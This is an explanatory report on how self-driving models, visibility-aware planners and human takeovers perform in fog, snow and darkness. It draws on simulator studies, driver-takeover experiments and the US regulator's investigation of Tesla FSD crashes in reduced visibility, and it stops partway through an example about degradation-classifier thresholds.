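A car whose detector misses vans in fog can still be safe if it drives slowly enough. Checking whether it does means testing the whole chain from camera image to speed, which researchers mostly do in simulation. In the tests of driving models described below, the results for fog, snow and darkness include the number of collisions along the planned paths but not the speed. Planners built to respond to poor visibility do keep further back or slow down, but researchers have tested them in only a few situations.

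### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test replays a recording of a human driver. The model receives the camera images up to a given moment and plans a path for the next few seconds. The tester scores the plan against the recording, then repeats this at the next moment, starting from where the human drove the car. Path error, often called L2 error, is the distance in metres between the car's planned and recorded positions, usually averaged over 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead. The collision rate is the share of plans that would have hit another road user.

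In a closed-loop test, a simulated car carries out its plans, so its next camera image depends on what it has just done, and mistakes can build up. Suppose fog makes a model drift 20 cm to the left every second. An open-loop test puts the car back in the middle of the lane before each plan, so the error never exceeds 60 cm. In a closed-loop test, the car crosses the lane line after about four seconds.

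Open-loop tests can also produce false crashes, because the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the model does. If the model brakes earlier than the human driver did, the vehicle behind drives through it, although a real driver would probably have braked too.

Fog makes this worse, because testers usually add it to images recorded in clear conditions. The human driver saw a clear road and had no reason to slow down. A model that sensibly slows down for the fog falls behind the human's position, and the test counts that gap as path error.

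*GraphWorld* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports both path error and closed-loop driving scores for several driving models. The closed-loop scores come from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, and combine the distance completed with penalties for violations. UniAD had the lowest path error, 0.73 metres, but a driving score of only 45.8. A version of ThinkTwice had the highest path error, 0.93 metres, but scored 63.3. Two versions of the paper's own model, also called GraphWorld, both had a path error of 0.81 metres but scored 76.7 and 50.8. Path error is therefore a poor guide to how well a model drives, even in ordinary conditions.

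### Driving models in fog, snow, darkness and glare

In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran open-loop tests on 5,689 frames from the nuScenes driving dataset. They altered the camera images and lidar data to imitate bad weather at three levels of severity, and averaged the results. For darkness, they altered only the images. The table gives the collision rate as a percentage of plans.

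| Model | Original | Fog | Snow | Rain | Darkness | Excess brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| VAD | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| DriveVLM | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

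A small change in a vehicle's path can be enough to cause a collision. In fog, UniAD's path error rose by about a quarter, from 0.66 to 0.81 metres, while its collision rate more than quadrupled.

OpenEMMA barely changed in any condition. The model plans from one front camera image and a five-second history of the car's own speed and steering. The fog did not affect that history, which came from a human who could see the road. If the model mostly continues what the human was doing, a worse image would have little effect on it, so its stability is not necessarily robustness. OpenEMMA also had the highest collision rate on the original images.

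Lidar and radar helped RoboDriveVLM in every condition. The version with these sensors did worst in darkness, the only condition in which Liao and colleagues left its lidar untouched, which suggests that it still depended heavily on the cameras.

Song and colleagues ran a similar test with four models. On clean images, all four had collision rates of 0.08% or 0.09%. In fog, the rate was 0.36% for SparseDrive, 0.19% for MomAD, 0.18% for DiffusionDrive and 0.17% for GraphWorld. Models that perform about equally on clean images can therefore differ by a factor of two in fog. The ranking of the best three means little, because they differ by at most 0.02 percentage points, or about one plan in a test set of about 6,000 frames.

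*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nuScenes images altered with an image-editing library at its highest severity setting. Snow worsened performance the most, raising UniAD's collision rate from 0.29% to 0.97% and DiffusionDrive's from 0.08% to 0.40%. Fog doubled CoIRL-AD's collision rate from 0.18% to 0.36% but raised its path error by only a centimetre, so checking path error alone would have suggested that fog had almost no effect.

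The same model can appear fragile or robust depending on which simulated fog it is tested in. UniAD's collision rate quadrupled in Liao and colleagues' fog but rose only from 0.29% to 0.32% in the fog that Fang and colleagues used. SparseDrive's collision rate in fog was 0.36% in one study and 0.12% in another. These figures are useful for comparing models within one test, but not for estimating the crash risk in fog of a given visibility range.

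The brightness tests also only roughly approximate glare. They brighten the picture, whereas a low sun can wash out one part of it and leave the rest usable.

### Did the models slow down?

The bad-weather results in these three studies don't include planned speeds, but the path errors give some indication of them. After three seconds, a car braking gently, at 2 m/s², is 9 metres behind one that kept its speed. In severe fog, UniAD's error at three seconds was 1.66 metres, compared with 1.51 metres on the original images. Unless most of the recorded cars were already moving very slowly, UniAD cannot have been braking even this gently in most of its plans. The same reasoning applies to the other models with small errors. For ST-P3, an older model whose average error rose from 3.28 to 5.77 metres in fog, the larger error could come from braking, acceleration or steering off the road.

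One result from Fang and colleagues bears more directly on speed, though it concerns random noise in the image, similar to the grain of a camera in low light, rather than weather. They used NAVSIM, a test between open and closed loop in which a simulator carries out one planned path but the surrounding traffic does not react. Noise reduced the progress score of all seven models, by between 0.1 and 12 points out of 100. If the models had slowed down out of caution, they should have kept a longer time to any collision, but their time-to-collision scores also fell, from 94.8 to 80.0 in the case of DiffusionDrive. The models got less far and had more close calls, which suggests that the noise made them drive worse rather than more cautiously.

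### Models that adjust themselves while driving

Fang and colleagues mainly wanted to restore a model's lost performance as the car drives. Their method, a form of test-time adaptation, changes about 0.01% of the model's parameters after each frame, using two signals that need no labels.

One signal rewards the perception software for being decisive. It uses entropy, which for a detection score q is

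−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1, so reducing it pushes scores towards the extremes. The other signal compares the car's predicted position with its actual position. The software undoes any parameter change that doesn't improve that match.

On average, adaptation removed 23% of the extra collisions caused by fog and 20% of those caused by snow. UniAD's collision rate in snow, for example, fell from 0.97% to 0.84%.

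The method is risky for a car in fog because reducing entropy pushes scores below 0.5 towards 0, including the 0.3 that a faintly visible pedestrian might get. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that reducing entropy alone can make a model confident in a wrong reading of the scene, which is partly why they added the motion signal.

But the motion signal is weaker than it appeared in the open-loop tests. In those tests, a human with a clear view was driving, so comparing the model's plan with the car's actual motion gave the model a hint about what a well-informed driver had just done. A self-driving car can compare its plan only with its own motion. If it plans to enter a fog bank at 90 km/h and then does so, the two match even if there is a stopped van inside.

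Fang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests, in which the model's decisions controlled the car's motion, on ten Bench2Drive routes with image noise but again no fog. Adaptation improved the driving score of all five models and reduced collisions for three. The best case was TransFuser++, which had a collision on three routes with clean images, seven with noisy ones and four after adaptation. SparseDriveV2 had a collision on two routes with clean images and eight with noisy ones, both before and after adaptation. Where the team tried several settings, they reported the one with the highest driving score, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

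### Keeping further back

Yang and colleagues gave their planner, VLM-CASE, an explicit response to poor visibility. As described earlier, a vision-language model classifies the weather and light, and the controller adds a margin to the gap required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety:

extra gap = (d₀ + kv)(1 − o)^α

Here v is the car's speed, o is the visibility score from 0 to 1, d₀ and k set the size of the margin, and α is between 0 and 1. An α below 1 makes the gap grow quickly as visibility starts to fall. If α is 0.5, a visibility score of 0.75 adds half of the full margin.

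Tests in the CARLA simulator compared VLM-CASE with three other controllers. One had no safety rule. Another applied VLM-CASE's safety rules but always assumed a dry road and perfect visibility. The third, VLM-MPC, used a vision-language model to choose the car's speed and following distance, without a formal limit on either. In one set of runs, each controlled car followed another car travelling at a steady speed between 40 and 90 km/h. The table gives the average gap between them in metres.

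| Condition | No safety rule | Fixed assumptions | VLM-MPC | VLM-CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 24 | 24 | 51 | 24 |
| Foggy day | 24 | 24 | 51 | 41 |
| Night, strong lighting | 24 | 24 | 51 | 39 |
| Night, no lighting | 24 | 24 | 51 | 48 |

At 90 km/h, VLM-CASE's average gap to the vehicle ahead grew from 36 metres on a clear day to 66 metres on the darkest night. A car with good brakes and a 1-second reaction time needs about 64 metres to stop from that speed on a dry road. At the wider gap, it could therefore stop in time even if the vehicle ahead hit something and halted at once, which the usual gap is too short to allow.

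Every car in this set of runs finished without a failure, so the runs could not show whether the wider gap prevents crashes. In another set, Yang and colleagues had the car in front brake hard to a stop. They counted a run as a failure if the car left its lane or stopped too close to the one ahead, even without a collision. They also tested versions of VLM-CASE that adapted only to visibility or only to grip. Each controller had 18 runs per condition.

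| Controller | Successes: dry, clear day | Successes: rain at night | Successes: snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| VLM-MPC | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Fixed assumptions | 18 | 17 | 9 |
| Adapts to visibility only | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Adapts to grip only | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| VLM-CASE (adapts to both) | 18 | 18 | 18 |

VLM-CASE succeeded in all 54 runs, but most of its advantage over fixed assumptions came from accounting for how slippery snow is. Adapting to visibility prevented one failure in 18 runs on the rainy night and none on snow. That failure was a loss of steering control. A car that starts further back can brake more gently, which leaves more grip for steering. Adapting to visibility also left more room for error in the rain, raising the average shortest time to collision from 2.7 to 4.6 seconds.

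None of the emergencies took place in fog. Fog also seems not to have affected the controllers' information about the car in front, since those with fixed behaviour kept the same gap in fog as on a clear day. The experiment therefore tests a car that registers poor visibility and still detects the vehicle ahead. It doesn't test the more dangerous case, in which the car doesn't detect the vehicle and the margin has no effect. The only runs on an empty road varied the grip, not the visibility.

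Delay is another weakness. The vision-language model starts a new assessment every 2 seconds and takes about 1.2 seconds to finish it. At 90 km/h, a car could travel 80 metres into a fog bank before its safety margin changed. The weather stayed the same during each run, so the simulations did not test the effect of this delay.

Yang and colleagues' visibility score passes some uncertainty to the controller, but it rates only the overall conditions, not whether a particular smudge might be a pedestrian. Manchingal and colleagues went further with a small racing car that slowed down when its network's uncertainty about the bend ahead was high, though not in fog.

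### Slowing before the view closes

In Nyberg and colleagues' crest simulation, described earlier, a planner that ignored hidden vehicles could not stop in time. One with a safety filter braked hard at the last moment, and the team's own planner slowed down in advance.

The safety filter checks each plan and overrides it if the plan would leave the car unable to stop for a hidden obstacle. The filter did not intervene for the first two seconds, then braked as hard as in an emergency. If a stationary vehicle was hidden behind the crest, the car stopped just in time. If there was no vehicle, the car accelerated sharply until the filter intervened again.

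The filter acted late because the planner had no information about it. At every step the planner commanded its target speed of 54 km/h, and the filter allowed this until the last moment when the vehicle could still stop.

Nyberg and colleagues' own planner looks five seconds ahead and takes account of how far the car will be able to see at each point along the way. It builds a tree of possible speeds and discards any branch from which the car could not stop for a hidden vehicle. It then compares the remaining branches by a cost that rises with jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and with the difference from the target speed:

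cost = jerk² + (speed − target speed)²

The planner adds up penalties over time. Sudden braking carries a high penalty because of the jerk, so the safe plan with the lowest total is to slow down early. The car stopped in time when the hidden vehicle was there, and it never needed the filter.

A car needs to behave this way in fog, but it can do so only if it knows in advance that its view will shrink. A map can show where a crest is. The edge of a fog bank may be visible from outside on a bright day, but at night the car may detect it only once inside. Even a planner that looks ahead would then have to brake as abruptly as the filter did.

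### What caution costs

VLM-CASE's gap in fog was 17 metres longer than on a clear day. At 65 km/h, the average speed in those runs, this delays an individual car by only about one second in total, however long the trip. But if every car were 5 metres long and kept the longer gap, a lane would carry about 37% fewer cars per hour.

On an empty road, VLM-CASE averaged 59 km/h on dry tarmac and 44 km/h on snow, which adds about 20 seconds per kilometre. It stayed in its lane in all 18 runs on snow, whereas the two controllers that kept their speed stayed in theirs in only six. Nyberg and colleagues do not give travel times, but the stopping rule allows about 41 km/h at the crest instead of 54, which adds about 2 seconds for every 100 metres of restricted view.

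Fog can limit a car's view for much longer than the crest of a hill does. On a wet road with a detection range of 50 metres, the stopping rule gives a top speed of 59 km/h. A car that would otherwise do 90 km/h loses about three and a half minutes over 10 km of such fog. Passengers might accept that delay, but a company with a large fleet would lose time on every foggy trip.

Song and colleagues' closed-loop results are mixed on whether safer driving has to be slower. One version of GraphWorld had a driving score of 76.7 and an efficiency score, which measures speed, of 80. Another had a driving score of 50.8 and an efficiency score of 168. The two versions were built on different models, which may explain the gap. When the team added GraphWorld to a single model, SparseDrive, both scores rose. A model that anticipates other drivers better may avoid some crashes without slowing down, though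 this can't help with a vehicle that the car's sensors have missed.

### What a simulator leaves out

Software that works well in simulated fog may fail in real fog. Without special training, the vision-language model in VLM-CASE identified the simulated weather correctly only 57% of the time. After training on 8,448 images from CARLA, it was correct 99.8% of the time, but the test images also came from CARLA. Mohamed and Huang found that training detectors on synthetic fog did not improve their performance in real fog, and the same could happen here. If the model classified real fog as clear weather, the car would shorten its following distance to the one it uses on clear days.

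None of these experiments includes a driver behind the car who can respond to it. Nyberg and colleagues place all other vehicles ahead, the only other vehicle in Yang and colleagues' runs is the one in front, and the traffic in the open-loop tests follows a recording. The safety filter's emergency braking at the crest therefore reduced only comfort. On a real road, a driver close behind in the same poor visibility might have hit the car. A developer who compared planners only by their collisions in these simulations would have no reason to prefer early, gentle slowing over a late emergency stop.

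A simulator can also test only the conditions that someone has programmed. VLM-CASE has three weather labels: clear, heavy rain and dense fog. It would have to classify a dust storm at dusk as one of these, and would set its following distance to suit that label.

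## Studies of drivers asked to take over when the system cannot see

If a car with a driver assistance system keeps its speed in fog, the supervising driver should slow it down. Psychologists have measured how quickly people can take over, mostly in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game, then uses a sound or message, called a takeover request, to signal that the person should drive. Takeover time is usually measured from the request until the person brakes, steers or switches off the automation.

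Most of these experiments simulate Level 3 automation, which lets drivers look away from the road until the car asks them to take over. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, and so ought to respond faster. But if the software misses a stopped van, it issues no request, and the driver has to notice the van unaided.

### How long a takeover takes

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tested 60 people on a simulated motorway at 120 km/h. Of those playing Tetris on a tablet, 90% had looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation after 7 to 8. Checking a mirror and the speedometer, which the team treated as a sign that the driver understood the situation, took 12 to 15 seconds.

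Another group only watched the road, as Level 2 drivers are supposed to. About 90% had their hands on the wheel within 2.5 seconds, but they reacted later than people who had driven manually throughout. The automated stretches had lasted only about five minutes.

Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, had 30 people watch videos while the car followed another at 80 km/h. When asked to take over, they took 3.1 seconds on average to press the button that returned control, then another 3.9 seconds to brake, accelerate or steer.

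The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Times also vary widely between individuals. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, cited by Wang and Zhou (2026) in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, people under no time pressure took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A warning long enough for the average driver can therefore be far too short for many others.

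### A hazard 50 metres away

A car at 90 km/h covers 25 metres per second. If a stationary vehicle comes into view 50 metres ahead, the driver has 2 seconds before impact. The table compares those 2 seconds with some of the measured times. The last column applies the stopping rule to a wet road (braking at 4 m/s²), on the generous assumption that full braking starts at the listed time.

| Response | Time | Distance covered at 90 km/h | Highest speed that allows a stop within 50 m |
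|---|---|---|---|
| Alert driver brakes (assumed) | 1 s | 25 m | 59 km/h |
| Hands on the wheel, 90% of people watching the road (Kuehn and colleagues) | 2.5 s | 63 m | 44 km/h |
| Takeover button pressed, average of people watching videos (Peng and colleagues) | 3.1 s | 78 m | 40 km/h |
| Automation off, 90% of people playing a game (Kuehn and colleagues) | 8 s | 200 m | 21 km/h |

At 90 km/h, the crash happens before any of the measured responses. Even on a dry road, the alert driver who brakes after 1 second hits the vehicle at 54 km/h. Because faster reactions can't solve this, the supervisor has to slow the car before the vehicle comes into view.

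Drivers have little to prompt them to take over. In fog, they may see a van no sooner than the software does, and the car's behaviour may not reveal the problem either. A driving model such as UniAD can stay close to its usual path in simulated fog even as its collision rate climbs, so the drive may feel smooth and normal. Drivers' one advantage is that they can usually tell it is foggy, but whether they act on this depends on how far they have come to trust the car's choice of speed.

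### Takeovers in fog, rain and snow

*Investigation of older driver's take-over control performance in highly automated vehicles* (Li, Blythe and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest comparison of weather conditions. Its 76 participants, half of them aged 60 or over, sat in a simulator that drove itself at 30 mph (48 km/h) in a city or 60 mph (97 km/h) on a motorway. After reading aloud from a tablet for a minute, they received a request to take over, 20 seconds before their car would reach a stationary car in its lane. Everyone drove once in each kind of weather. Time to collision is how many seconds remained before the participant's car would have hit the stationary one, measured when the participant's car had moved fully into the next lane.

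| Weather | Visibility (threshold not stated) | Time until driver signalled a lane change | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | about 1,000 m | 8.8 s | 9.4 s |
| Rain | about 400 m | 10.8 s | 7.3 s |
| Snow | about 200 m | 16.3 s | 4.5 s |
| Fog | about 100 m | 18.8 s | 2.8 s |

The researchers counted 75 collisions and critical encounters (those with less than 1.5 seconds to spare). Fifty happened in fog, 23 in snow, and two in clear weather or rain. Older drivers had 26 of the 50 in fog, so age made much less difference than the fog itself.

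Yet people responded to the request almost as quickly in fog as in clear weather. They had their eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 2.65 seconds in fog, compared with 2.52 in clear weather. Weather had no significant overall effect on the time to the first steering or pedal input, though younger drivers slowed from 3.1 seconds in clear weather to 4.2 in fog. A developer who measured only takeover time would have underestimated the danger of fog, because drivers were back in control before they could see what they had to avoid. On the motorway, a car that kept its speed would have come within 100 metres of the obstacle about 16 seconds after the request and reached it less than 4 seconds later.

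A real system would struggle to give a 20-second warning. A car at 60 mph travels 536 metres in that time, and no camera can detect a stationary car at that distance in fog with 100 metres of visibility. The simulator also left out slippery roads, which would have made the snow results worse. But its automation drove at the same speed in all weather, and a more cautious system would have given people more time.

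Peng and colleagues found no such effect of fog. They recorded 540 takeovers, half in clear air and half in fog with 140 metres of visibility (again with no stated threshold). Drivers took an average of 3.10 seconds to press the button in clear air and 3.15 in fog, and fog had no significant effect on the risk of a crash. But the car in front was only 44 to 89 metres away, so its tail lights stayed visible. The two experiments are compatible if fog endangers a takeover mainly by hiding the hazard. Peng and colleagues give much the same explanation and say that heavier fog still needs testing. Neither experiment covered darkness or low sun.

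### Colours, sounds and staged warnings

Better warnings can shorten reaction times by a few tenths of a second. In *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* (El Jouhri, el Sharkawy and colleagues, 2023), 45 people aged 18 to 28 played a phone game while a simulated car drove through fog with 300 metres of visibility. One group received only a warning sound. Two others also had an on-screen instruction to brake and either red or blue cabin lighting. Average reaction times were 3.23 seconds with sound alone, 3.08 with blue and 2.81 with red. Adding the screen and lighting made a significant difference, but the difference between red and blue was not significant.

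The automation braked by itself whenever the time to collision fell below 2 seconds. This happened in about 74% of takeovers in the red group, 89% in the blue group and 93% in the sound-only group, yet most participants thought they had handled the situation themselves. El Jouhri and colleagues attribute the frequent braking to short warnings and a cautious threshold for intervening. Drivers who don't notice that the car braked for them may learn that reacting late is good enough, but the automation can't brake for an obstacle that fog has hidden from its sensors.

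A staged warning alerts the driver that the system is nearing a limit, before the system disengages. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested one on 40 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car over three weeks. Half the drivers had a display that showed a small yellow cloud as the system neared a limit and a large red one when it was about to reach it, with text such as "Limited visibility, take back control". Sounds and steering-wheel vibrations marked the handover itself. The other half had a basic display.

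When fog blocked the sensors and the automation cut out, drivers with the staged warning stayed an average of 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. This benefit was present from the first session, but the warning did not improve driving after sharp bends, missing lane markings or traffic jams. Staying in lane also does not show that drivers slowed down enough for the fog. Drivers with the warning reported a higher workload, and their trust in the automation grew more over the three weeks, although their driving had improved in only one of the four situations.

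The content of the warning may also matter. Dou and colleagues tested 48 drivers in clear air, light fog and dense fog, comparing cues that recommended an action with cues that pointed out the hazard. Action cues improved the quality of takeovers in poor visibility, but the researchers warn that such cues could encourage complacency. Hazard cues made drivers more aware of their surroundings. Both kinds depend on the car detecting the hazard, so neither would help with a van that the car had missed.

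### Showing drivers how unsure the car is

A car could display its uncertainty continuously rather than only in an emergency. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues gave some drivers an animated heart on the instrument panel that beat faster as fog thickened, from 50 beats per minute at about 1,000 metres of visibility to 140 at about 90 metres. The 34 participants searched for shapes on a tablet during a 20-minute motorway drive, and the automation failed once, with 7 seconds' warning. Drivers with the display matched their trust to the conditions better, adjusted how much they watched the road, and took over more safely. The display also raised their workload and interfered with the tablet task.

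Kunze and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with similar results. Beller and colleagues displayed an uncertain-looking face in unclear situations, which gave drivers a longer time to collision. Helldin and colleagues used seven bars to show the car's confidence level. Drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than those who didn't, but took over faster, presumably because they knew when it was safe to look away.

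*Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which drivers were sharply divided over uncertainty displays, and a finding that low displayed confidence reduces trust. Lower trust is the right response if the car can't see, but the extra workload is harder to dismiss. *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues), a follow-up on separate displays for different driving functions, found that less experienced drivers benefited most.

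The main weakness of the heartbeat experiment is that the display was always right, because the researchers linked it directly to the simulated fog. A real car would have to estimate its own uncertainty. In Fauzan and Surya's tests, one vision-language model's stated confidence fell only from 95% on clear photographs to 90% in fog so thick that the model was guessing. If the heartbeat had been scaled to that confidence, from 50 beats per minute at full confidence to 140 at none, it would have sped up only from about 55 to 59, and drivers would have taken the steady beat as reassurance.

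When a system gives too many warnings and they are often false, people stop responding to them, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* reports an experiment with 30 drivers who could ask for information. They complied less with takeover requests when the system was right 67% of the time than when it was always right.

Rare hazards make false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that visibility becomes dangerous on one drive in 500, and that an alarm catches 95% of those drives but also sounds on 2% of the others. Only about one alarm in 11 would be justified. Tesla, which has changed its own degraded-visibility alert, faces the same trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. A quiet, continuous display interrupts less than an alarm, but drivers can ignore it too, and the experiments were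 too short to show whether they still look at it after a year.

### Are simulator drivers like owners?

These experiments can be criticized because the participants were not at risk and knew that something was going to happen. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) notes that reaction times in its simulator may be shorter than on real roads, where the automation drives for longer and takeover requests are rare. Some of its participants could roughly predict when the request would come. Practice also shortens reaction times. In the sound-only group tested by el Jouhri and colleagues, the average fell from 4.07 seconds on the first request to 2.95 on the fourth. An owner whose car meets thick fog after months of good weather is like a participant facing the first request.

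Measured takeover times also depend on the test equipment. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), people take over faster in realistic simulators than in basic ones, and more slowly when there is traffic around them. Kuehn and colleagues say that simulator times correlate well with times in real cars, whereas *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* warns that the two can differ substantially. Both can be true, since a simulator may rank warnings correctly even if its takeover times are inaccurate.

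Drivers seem to develop trust in automation quickly on real roads. In *Do you trust me?*, an experimenter in the back seat secretly stood in for the automation. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car swerved or braked for a hazard that appeared suddenly. This was reasonable because the car was handling the hazard, but the same habit would be dangerous if the car missed one. Early results from a second study by Kuehn and colleagues suggest that even well-rested people can't stay alert through long automated drives with nothing else to do.

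Owners may still do better than simulator drivers in one respect, because they often act without waiting for a request. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers from the ordinary trips of 364 people using Level 2 systems, and examined 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged. Drivers supervising a Level 2 system are supposed to step in unprompted, but experiments that measure response time from a request don't test whether they do.

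Taking over did not end the danger at once. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged, and in 78.5% of them the shortest time to collision came in the five seconds afterwards rather than the five before. A closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, so this doesn't mean the drivers made things worse. When drivers braked, the shortest time to collision came on average about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. At 90 km/h a car covers 30 metres in that time, which is more than half the distance a driver can see when visibility is 50 metres.

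These figures are not specific to fog. The recordings also came from people who had fitted their cars with logging equipment, and who may supervise more attentively than most drivers. Most importantly, each clip exists because a driver took over, so the data leave out drivers who trusted the car until it crashed, though crash reports might include them.

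## The US investigation of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Crash reports led the US regulator NHTSA to investigate Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance system. The investigation now covers nine crashes that happened with FSD engaged in conditions such as glare, fog or airborne dust.

Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the agency investigates possible defects in two stages. It first conducts a preliminary evaluation to look for signs of a safety defect. If it finds enough of them, it begins an engineering analysis, after which it can close the case or seek a recall.

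### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes under a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automation. In each crash, the car had entered an area of reduced visibility with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The car that hit the pedestrian was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

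On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The first estimate, 2,410,002 vehicles, stopped at the 2024 model year, while the second included cars up to 2026, so the increase doesn't mean the agency had found the problem in more designs.

The agency's figures for deaths and injuries need careful reading.

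| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Injury incidents | 1 | 2 |
| Number of injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Fatality incidents | 1 | 1 |
| Number of deaths | 1 | 1 |

The 2026 column lists two injury incidents but only one injury, and the agency does not explain the difference. It may have counted the fatal crash as an injury incident too, although it did not do so in 2024, when it described the injury crash as a separate event. Or it may have recorded an injury crash without the number of people hurt. The figures therefore support only one death and one injury.

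NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from reports under the standing order or from the media, and of the other two from the manufacturer. Its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no driver complaints. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

Investigators appear to have examined more crashes than they counted. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) concerns data the agency requested on 22 reported incidents, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) concerns data from a separate request about eight incidents. The two sets may overlap, and some incidents may have been unrelated to visibility.

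### Blind to the fog and to the car ahead

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's degradation detection system "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired camera visibility", or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. Again, FSD either did not detect that visibility was degraded or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency does not say how many of these crashes there were or how many are among the nine.

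Losing track of a vehicle requires a different remedy from never detecting it. If FSD detected a van at 80 metres and then lost it in a dust cloud, the software had good evidence that the van was still there and could have kept slowing down. If it never detected the van, only a general response to poor visibility could have helped. Degradation detection is meant to provide that response, but it relies on the same cameras.

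NHTSA has changed its description of the alleged defect. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described a failure to detect reduced visibility fully or to respond to it appropriately. By 2026, the agency was describing a failure to detect the degraded state and to warn the driver. A recall based on the second description could improve the warnings without changing the car's speed in fog. That would be a weak remedy, since even an alert driver can't stop in time if the car is going too fast for the fog.

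The investigation still covers speed to some extent. In its July 2026 information request, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe any braking or steering the car begins at or before the moment FSD disengages.

### After the radar

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, which made it more important to detect when the cameras had failed. The company developed a system to detect camera degradation at that time and installed it on new and existing cars through a software update.

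| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash under the standing order |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | The agency opens its preliminary evaluation |
| 18 March 2026 | The agency upgrades the case to an engineering analysis |

The dates suggest that the fatal crash prompted the update, and the agency refers to updates that Tesla made "in response to known subject crashes". The dates don't show when Tesla learned of the crash or whether its engineers already knew of the weakness. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that the report came seven months after the crash.

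Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and told the agency that the update may have affected three of them, had the cars been running it. It identified no likely effect on the other six. An effect could be an alert that came a second earlier, which would not necessarily have prevented a crash.

Land Line reports that failures occurred both before and after software updates. The agency makes a weaker claim, that the data "raise concerns" about both the original and updated systems. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The published evidence against the updated version is therefore mainly Tesla's estimate of three in nine.

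An internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" may contain better evidence. Tesla submitted it during the preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The agency has requested the related emails, meeting notes and test records. The title alone proves little, because the document could be an engineer's argument for keeping radar or a list of crashes that radar had prevented.

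The agency also requested any tests in reduced visibility from before and after the switch to cameras. Comparing similar Teslas with and without radar in the same fog would measure the effect of removing the radar. Comparisons between Tesla and its rivals can't isolate that effect, because their cars differ in many other ways.

### How a degradation classifier decides

In its July request, NHTSA names two versions of the software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The second appears to be the update. For each version, NHTSA asks for the threshold, the error counts, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data.

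Software of this type is a classifier that takes camera images and scores how likely it is that the view is degraded. If the score exceeds a threshold, the car treats the view as degraded and can alert the driver, slow down or disengage. There are four possible outcomes: a true positive (it detects a degraded view), a false negative (it misses a degraded view), a false positive (it flags a good view as degraded) and a true negative (it does not flag a good view).

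Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car drives for 10,000 minutes and has a dangerously poor view in 100 of them. Engineers could choose between two thresholds.

| Threshold | Poor views detected | Poor views missed | False alarms | Minutes classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 198 | 97.9% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 99.4% |

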